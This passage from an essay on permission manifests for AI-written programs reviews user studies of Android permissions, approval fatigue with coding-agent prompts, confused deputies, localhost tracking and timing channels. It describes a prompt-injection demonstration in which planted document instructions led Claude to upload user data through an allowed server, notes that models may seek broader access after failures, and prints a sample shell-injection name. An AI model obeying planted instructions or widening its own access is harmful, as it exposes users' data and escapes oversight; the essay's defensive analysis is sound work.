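Much of that effort went into running the program, finding out which permission was missing, adding it and trying again, then repeating the process after each update. An AI agent can do this repetitive work. Aletheia's cost of 22 cents per file suggests that testing is now cheap, and testing a finished program should usually cost even less because a model doesn't have to redo the work for every run.

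An agent could also take the same shortcut as human developers and grant everything. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some models turn to broader access when something fails. It would be safer if the agent proposed a manifest and a separate program tried removing or narrowing each line and ran the tests.

Someone other than the agent also has to decide what the tests require. Shi and colleagues make this a condition of their method, because otherwise a malicious rule could define the upload as part of the task. Similarly, if the AI tool wrote the invoice program's tests, it could include one that checks for the log file, which would make permission to write the log appear necessary. AI can do most of the tightening of a manifest, but a person still has to decide whether the company wants a log.

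## Whether people read and understand permission lists

Even a complete and tight manifest protects nobody if the person who approves it doesn't read it or misunderstands it. Much of the evidence comes from phone users, who have had to approve permissions for well over a decade. More recent evidence comes from programmers who approve the actions of coding agents.

### What Android users noticed and understood

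Three of the researchers who had measured over-requests in Android apps later studied the people who approved those requests. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed and observed another 25. At the time, Android showed an app's permissions only at installation.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched participants install a coupon app in a coffee shop, without mentioning security. Of 24 participants, 4 looked at the permissions (17%), 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it was there. With so few people, the true share could be from 5% to 37%, but the result is consistent with the survey. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it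 but had stopped.

Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three questions right. Overall, 21% of answers were right, but 53% included at least one correct option.

In many of their mistakes, respondents overestimated what an app could do. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

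People also had trouble working out what an app couldn't do. The researchers asked the 25 interviewees whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app lacked permission to send texts, 11 thought it could, often because it had internet access or a permission listed under "Phone calls". One of the 11 had some experience writing Android apps but didn't know whether sending texts needed a separate permission.

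This is a serious problem for manifests, because a reviewer relies on what a manifest leaves out. The invoice manifest's three lines reassure only a reader who knows that starting another program would need a fourth line. Android users had 134 permissions to keep in mind.

Five of the 25 interviewees did much better. They had paid attention to permissions before or during the study and correctly explained at least 70% of an app's permissions. Two of them had cancelled an app's installation because of its permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles, so Felt and colleagues suggest that a few expert users might be able to warn everyone else. A company could apply the same idea more reliably by having one trained person review every new capability.

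### Asking at the moment of use

Since version 6.0, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while people are using an app, so they have some context for the decision, such as having just pressed a button to take a photo.

Before that change, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied how much context mattered. They gave 36 people modified phones that recorded 27 million uses of permissions in a week. They then showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants wanted to block 35% of the 423 requests they saw. About half of those requests seemed irrelevant to the app's purpose. Participants wanted to block 43% of requests from apps that were not visible on screen, compared with 29% from visible apps.

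These were opinions in an interview, and people might decide differently when a prompt interrupts them. Asking every time would be impractical, because apps checked the most sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour for each person. Asking only the first time is also a problem, because someone might let an app use their location while they look at a map without expecting it to track them when the screen is off.

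In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) had 1,719 people in ten countries run a research app on their own phones for 30 days. The app logged about 36,000 real decisions to grant or deny a permission. Participants denied 16.7% of requests overall, including 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. So many users seem to consider whether a request makes sense. But the study didn't establish which requests were harmful, so we can't tell from it how often people made the right choice.

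*Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which combined settings from 4,636 Android users with interviews and large surveys, found that several of these misunderstandings were still common despite prompts at the moment of use. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) asked 132 Android users whether particular apps on their phones currently had particular permissions. When the app had the permission, 49% of answers were correct. When it didn't, 34% were correct, 31% were wrong, and the rest were "I don't know". This was partly a test of memory, and a reviewer would have the manifest to look at. But it suggests that people soon lose track of what they have granted, so a reviewer who sees only the newest line of a manifest may not remember the others.

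### How programmers respond to coding agents' prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

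The 93% figure can't establish this by itself. Suppose a careful person would refuse a share $b$ of all requests. Let $d$ be the chance that a real user refuses one of those, and $f$ the chance that the user refuses an acceptable request. The overall share of refusals is then

$$bd + (1-b)f.$$

If 7% of requests are bad and the user refuses exactly those, then $b = 0.07$, $d = 1$ and $f = 0$, and the user accepts 93%. A user who ignores the text and refuses 7% of requests at random also accepts 93%, but lets through 93% of the bad ones. At that acceptance rate, most interruptions change nothing, which gives people a reason to stop reading. To find out how many bad requests users catch, someone has to include some on purpose.

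Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a coding study for which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

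Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue. The 17% is more worrying for manifests. Most testers missed the command even before they had seen many prompts, so asking people less often may help but probably won't be enough.

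The August post also has data from ordinary use. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This is mildly encouraging because a manifest is more like a plan than a permission prompt, since it comes up less often and describes a whole piece of work. However, people may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they check for danger.

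### How well people find flaws by reading code

These results look bad for manifests, but reading code is also unreliable. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. After a database error, the program logged the user's email address and unencrypted password, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

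The researchers assigned the reviewers to four groups. One received no special instructions, and the other three had to look for security problems, two of them with a checklist:

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
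| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling people to look for security problems made a large difference. The checklists didn't significantly improve on that, even though both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. The reviewers who finished may have been more diligent than average, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the study dropped out.

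An earlier experiment had a similar result. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people about 140 lines of Java code that failed to check its input properly. After the first review, the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Sixty people (41%) still didn't find it.

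A manifest wouldn't have exposed either flaw in the 2022 study. Calculating an MD5 value has no effect on the outside world, and a program that keeps a log needs permission to write to it. Reading a manifest and reading code catch different mistakes, so we can't rank them by comparing these percentages with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But the code review a company would give up by switching to manifests often misses serious flaws, even in a change of 160 lines, so manifests should be compared with that review rather than with a perfect one.

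These experiments used code that researchers had written. The evidence on AI-written changes mostly measures how much review they get, with little on how many flaws the reviews find. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on popular GitHub projects. About 61% received no review, and AI systems alone reviewed most of the rest. Only about 16% of all the pull requests had a human reviewer.

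That doesn't necessarily mean people neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, a human reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments aren't all careful criticism, because Duma and colleagues put short messages such as "thanks" in the same category as detailed feedback.

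*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

### Are professional reviewers different from phone users?

Professional reviewers know what a file path is and are paid to look for problems, whereas someone installing a coupon app is focused on getting coupons and may never have heard of a permission. So it would be unfair to assume that only 3% of programmers could answer three questions about a manifest.

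Expertise seems to help. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tried out their code on two security engineers, and both found the two flaws. In the experiment, many participants who missed the use of MD5 said they didn't know enough about the subject. A programmer would probably understand `connect rates.example` better than the average Android user understood "Full Internet access", which only 11% of respondents explained completely correctly.

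Expertise protects less against inattention. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and the dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious. In the 2022 review experiment, 71% of participants had at least three years of professional experience, but participants without security instructions missed most of the flaws. Several said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. Three said finding this kind of flaw wasn't their responsibility.

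The reviewer's goal therefore matters a lot. A programmer who approves a command halfway through a task wants to get past the prompt, like someone installing an app. A person whose job is to decide whether the invoice program needs a second server is closer to the reviewers who were told to look for security problems. Showing a permission request doesn't by itself make people review it that way, as Anthropic's test demonstrated. The company has to make someone responsible for the decision and give them time to make it.

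### Naming resources and showing what is absent

The Android studies suggest that a manifest would be easier to judge if it named the exact resource, since broad headings led Android users to imagine powers the app didn't have. A reviewer who sees `connect rates.example` instead of "network access" can check whether that server publishes exchange rates. Researchers would still need to test whether exact names help people who review programs.

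A manifest can also state what the program can't do. With a small fixed set of categories, the invoice program's list might be:

```
reads            /finance/invoices/
writes           /finance/summary.csv
contacts         rates.example
starts programs  none
reads settings   none
```

The last two lines don't grant anything, but they save the reader from having to remember which other capabilities exist. The runtime would have to enforce them like the rest. Felt and colleagues similarly recommended reducing Android's permissions to a set small enough for people to remember.

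They also recommended describing risks instead of resources. For the invoice program, a tool could combine the first and third lines into a warning: "This program may be able to send the contents of invoices to `rates.example`." Many reviewers would miss this if they judged each line separately. The warning could be a false alarm, since the Joe-E version of the program keeps the invoices away from the connection. The tool would need to account for such restrictions, because people will soon ignore a warning that appears on every program, as they already ignore other prompts.

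### Giving reasons without persuading the reviewer

Phone users often blocked a request because it seemed irrelevant to the app's purpose. A reviewer likewise can't judge `connect files.example` without knowing the task, so the manifest should appear next to a description of the task.

The program's author may not be the right person to supply the reasons. Cao and colleagues found that people denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The difference remained after they adjusted for the person, the app and the type of permission. But they also cite earlier research in which a significant share of apps' explanations were incorrect. A false explanation can therefore make people more willing to approve a request.

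This matters more when an AI tool writes the explanation, because it can produce a plausible one for almost any capability. For this reason, Anthropic's engineers designed their automated check to receive only the user's messages and the actions that Claude proposes. They excluded Claude's own messages because a persuasive one might lead the check to allow a dangerous action.

A human reviewer could work in a similar way. The review page could start with the task in the requester's own words, then show the new capability and the code that uses it, such as a call path from Capslock. The AI tool's explanation would come last, after the reviewer has had time to consider whether the task needs the capability. The explanation would still help when the need isn't obvious, for example if `files.example` holds the list of bank holidays.

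### Asking only when something has changed

The fewer questions people get, the more attention they can give each one. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes that a phone shouldn't ask again when an app requests the same data under similar circumstances, but should treat the request differently if the circumstances have changed. Capability diffs can do something similar for programs. If only 2% of updates add a capability, as with Go packages, a reviewer responsible for 100 updates has about two questions to answer, while command prompts for the same work could number in the hundreds.

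The reviewer still needs to see the old lines. Suppose the next version of the invoice program has this diff:

```
  read     /finance/invoices/
+ read     /finance/payroll/
  connect  rates.example
  write    /finance/summary.csv
```

If the page showed only the new line, the reviewer might approve it because an accounting program can reasonably read the payroll. If the page also shows the connection, the reviewer can more easily notice that the program could now send salaries to an outside server. Circumstances can also change while the manifest stays the same. A different company might take over `rates.example`, or the accounts department might start saving employees' medical claims in the invoices folder. To address this, a company could put an expiry date on each approval or require a new review when a folder's use changes.

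Reviewers could still answer carelessly even if they are rarely asked. The acceptance rate won't show whether they do, but a company can check by running a small version of Anthropic's test. It could occasionally show a reviewer a manifest with a capability that the task clearly doesn't need, such as read access to the payroll for an image-resizing program. As in Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen would change, so a wrong approval would do no harm. If reviewers approve most of these manifests, the company shouldn't treat their approval of real ones as evidence that the programs are safe.

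## Authority that the manifest does not show

Even an attentive reviewer with an accurate manifest can underestimate what a program can do, because the manifest lists the program's permissions but not its full authority. The program might use a resource that no permission guards, get another program to act for it, use a permitted connection for a different purpose, or signal through something like the timing of its requests. Enforcing the manifest would not prevent any of these.

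### Resources that no permission guards

A permission protects information only if every way of getting that information requires the permission. Android apps normally get protected information through Android's own library, which checks their permissions. But apps can also make requests directly to the Linux kernel underneath, which doesn't make all the same checks.

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that took advantage of such gaps. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular Android apps on modified phones for ten minutes each, while software tapped the screen at random. They then searched the network traffic for protected information sent by apps that had no permission to read it. When they found some, they took an app apart to see how it had got the information, and searched all the other apps for the same code.

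| Information | Apps seen sending it without permission | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's unique number (IMEI) | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's network hardware address | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's hardware address | 5 | 355 |
| The phone's GPS location | 1 | 1 |

The last column is a poor guide to how many apps got around the permissions, because it includes apps that may never run the code and apps that had the permission anyway. Of the 12,408 apps with code for reading the phone's network address, only 748 lacked the permission. (For the router's address, the paper's introduction says 5 apps contained the code, but its detailed results support a number in the hundreds.) The middle column is probably too low, because random tapping rarely gets past a login screen and the researchers looked only for identifiers and locations.

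The 12,408 apps all contained Unity, a popular game engine. A network hardware address identifies a phone, so advertisers can use it for tracking. Apps need a permission to read the address through Android's library, but Unity's code requested it from the kernel instead.

A router's address can reveal where a phone is, because companies keep databases of routers' locations. Android stored the address in a system file that any app could read. Code from OpenX, an advertising company, first requested the address through Android's library and read the file only if Android refused, so the code could still get the address when a user denied the permission.

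Google announced fixes for many of these problems in Android 10, but they didn't help people whose phones couldn't run it. A more general defence is to give programs only one way to reach the outside world. A WebAssembly module, for example, can't do what Unity did unless the host supplies a function for it. Joe-E and Scala's safe mode have a similar effect, as long as their approved libraries have no gaps.

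### How Meta and Yandex used localhost

A device can also send network messages to itself, at an address called localhost. Developers often use it to test websites on their own computers. Until 2025, any Android app with ordinary internet permission could listen for these messages, and the major browsers let web pages send them in at least some forms. Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex used localhost to connect people's web browsing with their identities in apps. Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridges to Self*, describe how Meta's method worked:

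1. A user opened the Facebook or Instagram app, which went on listening in the background.
2. The user then visited a website that contained the Meta Pixel, an advertising script found on millions of sites.
3. The script sent an identifier from one of the browser's cookies to the app through localhost.
4. The app forwarded the identifier to Meta's servers, where Meta could match it to the user's account.

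Private browsing, clearing cookies and using a VPN didn't prevent the match. In Yandex's version, the app gave the phone's advertising identifier to the script on the web page, and the script sent it to Yandex. Yandex's apps also waited about three days before they started listening, so a ten-minute test like Reardon and colleagues' would have missed them. Yandex had used localhost since 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings.

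In April 2025, Vlummens and colleagues used a browser in the United States that imitated an Android phone to visit 100,000 popular websites. On 17,368 of them, a script tried to connect to localhost using WebRTC, a technology meant for uses such as video calls. Meta was responsible for 99% of these. In a follow-up test, Meta's script tried to connect on 78% of the sites before the visitor agreed to any cookies. These figures are counts of websites and don't measure how many people Meta tracked.

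Website owners may not have known about it either. IMDEA Networks (2025), where several of the researchers work, said there was no evidence that Meta or Yandex had told the owners. *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android* (Girish, Acar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Google representative who said the companies had used browser features "in unintended ways that blatantly violate our security and privacy principles".

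The permissions of the Facebook app and the browser showed only that each could use the internet. The invoice program's manifest is more specific, since `connect rates.example` doesn't include localhost. But a manifest also needs a separate entry for accepting connections, because Meta's apps received the identifiers by listening for connections.

### The local-network permission

Chrome now asks the user before a website connects to the user's own device or to others on the local network. Vlummens and colleagues date the prompt to version 142, in October 2025. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says the aim is to protect devices such as routers from malicious websites and to stop sites from using the local network to identify people. The prompt also replaced an earlier project with similar aims, so it was not simply a response to Meta and Yandex. According to Chromium, Chrome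 145 splits the permission in two, so a user can let a website reach a printer without letting it reach apps on the user's phone.

As of January 2026, the prompt covered ordinary web requests by default but covered WebRTC, which Meta had used, only as an experiment. Chrome had already blocked Meta's particular WebRTC technique in another way. In February, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced that the prompt would also cover WebSockets, which Meta had used briefly. Vlummens and colleagues found further ways around the prompt. One used the phone's public internet address, which Chrome's check didn't recognise as local. In another, a web page looked up a made-up device name that contained the data, and the phone broadcast the name to the local network, where a listening app could read it. The researchers found no websites that used either method.

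Android 17 also has a new permission, but Android Developers' *Local network permission* describes it as covering other devices on the network and doesn't mention localhost. In March 2026, Android Developers' beta documentation described a separate localhost permission that both apps would have had to declare before they could communicate. By October, a later version of the same page, *Behavior changes*, no longer listed it. Android 17 does block localhost messages between a phone's work and personal profiles. Messages within one profile still work, according to a guide for businesses by Bayton. Users therefore mostly depend on their browser to stop this kind of tracking. Android would have granted the separate permission at installation without a prompt, but the permission would have added a line to each app's manifest that a reviewer could question.

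Android 17 also lets an app show a system menu from which the user picks one device on the network. The app can then connect to that device without the local-network permission. This is much like Polaris, which gave Excel access to a spreadsheet when the user opened it. It is safer than access to the whole network, but an app whose manifest lacks the permission may still be able to reach the user's television.

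### Programs that act for other programs

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic example of a program misusing its power for someone else, in what its author, Norm Hardy, called a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered its customers a compiler. The compiler could write to its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder as the statistics, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

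Accurate manifests would have shown that the customer had no power over the bills and that the compiler had a reasonable power to write in its own folder. The compiler was the customer's deputy, and it was confused because it used its own power on a file that the customer had chosen. Tymshare could have made the compiler check each name against a list of protected files, but every other program that accepts file names would have needed a similar check. In a capability system, the customer has to open the debugging file and pass it to the compiler, as the Unix shell does for `cat`. A customer who can't open the billing file therefore can't pass it to the compiler.

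Phone apps can be deputies too. Android apps can ask each other for services by sending messages, and an app with a permission may use it on behalf of an app without it. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues found, for example, that an app with no permission to control Wi-Fi could get Android's Settings app to switch Wi-Fi on or off by imitating the message that a home-screen button sends.

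Their solution was to reduce an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged one. If the deputy has the permissions $P_d$ and the requester has $P_r$, the deputy handles the request with only

$$P_d \cap P_r,$$

the permissions they both have. The requester can't control Wi-Fi, so Settings can't do it on the requester's behalf. But this could also interfere with useful deputies. Many Android apps don't need the camera permission because they open the phone's own camera app, where the user presses the button. If Android applied the rule strictly, all those apps would have to request the camera, and their manifests would be longer and more alarming.

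The rule also wouldn't stop apps that cooperate without sending messages. In Reardon and colleagues' study, some apps contained code from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. If an app had permission to read the phone's IMEI, Baidu's code could save the number in a hidden file in shared storage. The same code in an app without permission could then read the number from that file. When the researchers put a false number in the file, the code sent it to Baidu. They found the code in 153 apps, 20 of which lacked the permission. People had installed those 20 apps at least 700 million times in total, but the researchers saw only eight apps send the IMEI without permission.

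A reviewer can put an upper limit on this kind of authority by tracing who uses a program's output. Let $P(q)$ be the permissions of a program $q$, and let $R(p)$ contain the program $p$ and every program that $p$ can influence, directly or through others. Leaving aside signals such as timing, the authority of $p$ is then at most

$$A(p) \subseteq \bigcup_{q \in R(p)} P(q).$$

Miller and Shapiro point out that limits like this can reliably rule out an effect, but otherwise show only that it may be possible. The invoice program's limit includes sending email because the nightly job emails the program's summary to the whole staff. The reviewer would have to read the job's code to find out whether the invoice program could also choose the recipients. If the job uses a fixed list of addresses, the invoice program controls only the text.

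The limit could be much higher if an AI assistant also reads the summary, because the program could write instructions there that might redirect the assistant. If the assistant can open the payroll, payroll access belongs in $A(p)$ as a "maybe".

It would help reviewers if each `write` line in a manifest came with a list of the programs that read the file. Somebody would have to keep that list up to date, because new readers can be added after a program is approved. For example, a company might approve an invoice program and, a year later, connect an AI assistant that reads a file the program writes. This would increase the invoice program's authority without changing its code or its manifest.

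### What a host name leaves open

The line `connect rates.example` restricts connections only by server name, so if the server accepts uploads, the manifest permits the program to upload the whole invoices folder.

The reviewer also may not be able to tell from a host name who will receive the data, because the customers of a large service often share one. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in *Claude Pirate* (2025). Anthropic's Claude could run code in a sandbox that was allowed to contact only a short list of servers, including one of Anthropic's own that lets customers upload files to their accounts. Instructions planted in a document could lead Claude to upload a user's data with an attacker's access key, which put the data in the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as configured, because the server was on the list.

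The owner of a permitted server can also start using it for something new. Meta's apps forwarded the browser identifiers to `graph.facebook.com`, which Facebook's apps also use for ordinary requests. If Android manifests had listed individual servers, the entry for this one would have been the same before and after the tracking began.

A domain name doesn't show which machine will receive a request. Yandex's domain `yandexmetrica.com` resolved to localhost, so a web page that seemed to contact a server on the internet was really contacting an app on the same phone. The Brave browser blocked web requests that addressed localhost by its usual name or IP address, but let requests to Yandex's domain through.

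Permission to read can mislead in the same way. The photo app Shutterfly had permission to read users' photos but not to access the users' location. Phones can store a photo's coordinates in the image file, and Reardon and colleagues saw the app extract these coordinates and send them to Shutterfly's server. They say the company may not have meant to get around the location permission. Even so, users who granted access to their photos also granted access to a record of where they had been.

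The runtime and the host can narrow what a `connect` line permits. The runtime can look up the server's address and refuse to connect if it leads back to the device or the local network. For a shared service, the host can add the company's access key to each request and reject requests that use any other key, which would have stopped the upload in Rehberger's demonstration. It can also restrict the request itself, for instance by allowing only one fixed web address with nothing added to it.

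The invoice program doesn't need a connection at all. A separate job could download the exchange rates at six every morning and save them in a file, and the manifest would become:

```
read     /finance/invoices/
read     /finance/rates.json
write    /finance/summary.csv
```

The download job never reads the invoices, so they can't affect what it sends. This works because the program needs the same information from the server every day. A program that checks customers' credit ratings has to send something about each customer, so the reviewer needs to know who runs the server and what they do with the data.

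### Signals through timing and shared hardware

A program may be able to leak data even if it can't choose the contents of any message. In the WASI version of the invoice program, malicious code in the component that reads the invoices could choose how many times to call `today`, the function that returns the exchange rates. Suppose each call leads to one request to `rates.example`, and the code makes between 1 and 16 calls a night. Whoever runs the server can count the requests, and learns

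$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}$$

of information. An eight-digit account number contains $\log_2 10^8 \approx 26.6$ bits, so the program could send one in seven nights. If the company limits the program to one call a night, the code could still use the time of that call as a signal. The fixed download at six o'clock avoids both problems.

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. A good manifest would show some of the ways it could do so, such as writing a file or sending a message. The program might also hide data in the bill for its services, which its owner has a legitimate reason to see. Lampson used the term covert channels for routes that nobody designed for communication. For example,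 a program could keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0, and a second program could read the signal by timing its own work.

A manifest can't usefully list all such channels. Two programs can communicate through anything they share, including the processor, memory and disk, if one can affect it and the other can notice the effect. Every program uses a processor and some memory, so an entry such as "uses the processor" would appear in every manifest and give the reviewer no useful information. A complete list would also depend on the hardware, so it could become wrong when the company moved the program to a new machine. Miller and Shapiro leave these channels out of their analysis because they study models of access control, and the channels arise in how real systems implement a model.

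A program can also leak information without trying to send any. This is usually called a side channel, though Reardon and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include things like Android's unprotected router file. They cite earlier research that inferred people's locations from their phones' power consumption, and a covert channel in which one app made a phone vibrate and another read the message from the motion sensor.

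The best-known case involving shared hardware is Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses that researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still affect how quickly it later reads from memory. By timing those reads, a program could work out the contents of memory it wasn't supposed to access. This was a particular problem for systems that run untrusted code in the same process as other code, as web browsers did and as object-capability languages and WebAssembly runtimes often do. Browser makers gave web pages less precise clocks, and some moved each website into its own process.

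Defences against timing channels usually make a channel slower or less reliable without removing it. WASI treats the clock as an import, so a reviewer can see which components have an easy way to measure time. But the import list doesn't show which components can cause delays for others to measure, and an outside server can measure them with its own clock. A company can run a sensitive program on a separate machine and release its results at a fixed time, but this costs money and makes the program slower.

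Whether this is worth doing depends mostly on how much data an attacker needs. At 4 bits a night, it would take about 27,000 years to leak five megabytes of scanned invoices, but only 64 nights to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Programs that share a processor can signal much faster. A company could reasonably accept the risk for the invoice program, but it should keep untrusted code away from machines that handle valuable keys.

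### Which approaches close which routes

The table compares how well the approaches described earlier deal with each problem. "Closed" means that a program can't use the route as long as the trusted base is correct. The flaws in Wasmtime show that it sometimes isn't. Process permissions include Deno's and Android's. The Deno entries assume that the user hasn't let the program start subprocesses, because allowing that would leave every route open.

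Object-capability languages and typed capabilities protect best against confused deputies, but only where programs pass each other references instead of names. Neither can control an email job or AI assistant that runs outside the system and reads a file later.

| Route | Object-capability languages | Typed capabilities | WASI | Process permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resource that no permission guards | Closed, if the approved library has no gaps | Closed, if the approved library has no gaps and code can't run outside commands | Closed, because code can reach outside only through imports | Narrowed, but some resources have had no check, such as Android's router file and Deno's early imports |
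| Another program acts for the code | Narrowed, by passing references instead of names | Narrowed, in the same way | Narrowed, by preopened directories and separate components | Open, because programs pass each other names and files |
| A permitted channel used for another purpose | Narrowed, if a wrapper restricts the request | Narrowed, and closed for wrapped data if no tool can send it | Open by default, but a filtering component can narrow it | Open, because the check covers at most the server's name or address |
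| Timing and shared hardware | Open | Open | Open, though leaving out the clock import makes measurement harder | Open |

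## Harm within granted capabilities, and what a reviewer must still read

The remaining condition on a manifest is sufficiency, meaning that the reviewer can tolerate any harm the program could do within it. Whether a manifest meets this condition often depends on code that has no capabilities.

### Four failures with an unchanged manifest

Suppose the invoice program still has its original three-line manifest. The exchange-rate server returns a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro, so an invoice for $1,100 is worth €1,000. If the AI tool's code multiplies by the rate when it should divide, the summary will show €1,210, even though the program has read the right folder, contacted the right server and written the right file.

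The program can also destroy a correct result. If the server returns an empty table and the code treats the missing rates as zero, a column of zeros replaces yesterday's summary. Here a better manifest would help, because `write` covers both creating a file and overwriting one. If the program could only add a new dated file each day, yesterday's figures would survive.

A third failure happens in another program. Suppose the nightly email job builds a shell command for each customer by pasting in the name from the summary. A customer registers as `Acme; rm -r /finance`, and the invoice program copies the name unchanged. The shell treats everything after the semicolon as a second command and deletes the folder, though the invoice program can't delete anything. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a real flaw of this sort. GitHub Copilot added code to a Microsoft project, data-formulator,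 that put a table name from the user straight into a database query, so a user could have supplied database commands instead. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks. A manifest would have listed the same database access before and after the fix.

The fourth failure is in a pure function. The company adds a web portal for its staff, and the AI tool writes this rule for who may log in:

```scala
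def mayLogIn(a: Account, typed: Hash, today: Day): Boolean =
  typed == a.stored && today <= a.expires || a.isAdmin
```

The function compares a scrambled form of the typed password with the stored one and checks that the account hasn't expired. Administrators' accounts never expire, so the tool added an exception for them. But Scala groups `&&` more tightly than `||`, so the exception also bypasses the password check, and anyone can log in as an administrator with any password. Parentheses around the last two conditions would fix it.

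This function holds no capabilities, and Scala's safe mode would accept it. It controls access because its caller holds the capabilities and uses them whenever the function returns `true`. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) warns that errors in security-related changes can get past tests and static analysis without any visible failure. That could easily happen here, since the function returns the correct result for all ordinary staff and for administrators who type the right password.

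Some people already rely on unread code in this position. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser written by AI agents, which splits shell commands into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant, uses the result to decide whether a command matches one that its user has already approved. Stannard rarely reads the parser's code, although a mistake in it can lead Netclaw to run a command that nobody approved.

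### What goes wrong in AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* compares static-analysis results from before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 public GitHub repositories, and reports 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it, 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

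The correctness figure is almost certainly too low. More than four-fifths of those errors were undefined names, which a tool can easily detect, but no general-purpose tool can determine that the invoice program should divide by the exchange rate.

Comparisons of AI-generated and human code have produced conflicting results. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written pull requests as in human ones. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*, the averages were 10.83 problems per AI-written pull request and 6.45 per human one, and the gap was widest for logic and correctness errors. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from this finding.

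In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones from late 2024 to mid-2025. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Projects reverted 6.1% of the merged changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% from people and 14.5% from Devin, another coding agent. Reverts are an imperfect measure because somebody has to notice the problem first. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also found fewer warnings overall in AI-written code than in matched human code, though for high-risk warnings the result depended on the programming language.

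The kinds of defect matter more here than the totals. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long, partly, the researchers think, because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. Most of the models were old, but the researchers also gave a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, 600 tasks chosen because they tended to produce problems. About two-thirds of its answers had defects and a third had security warnings.

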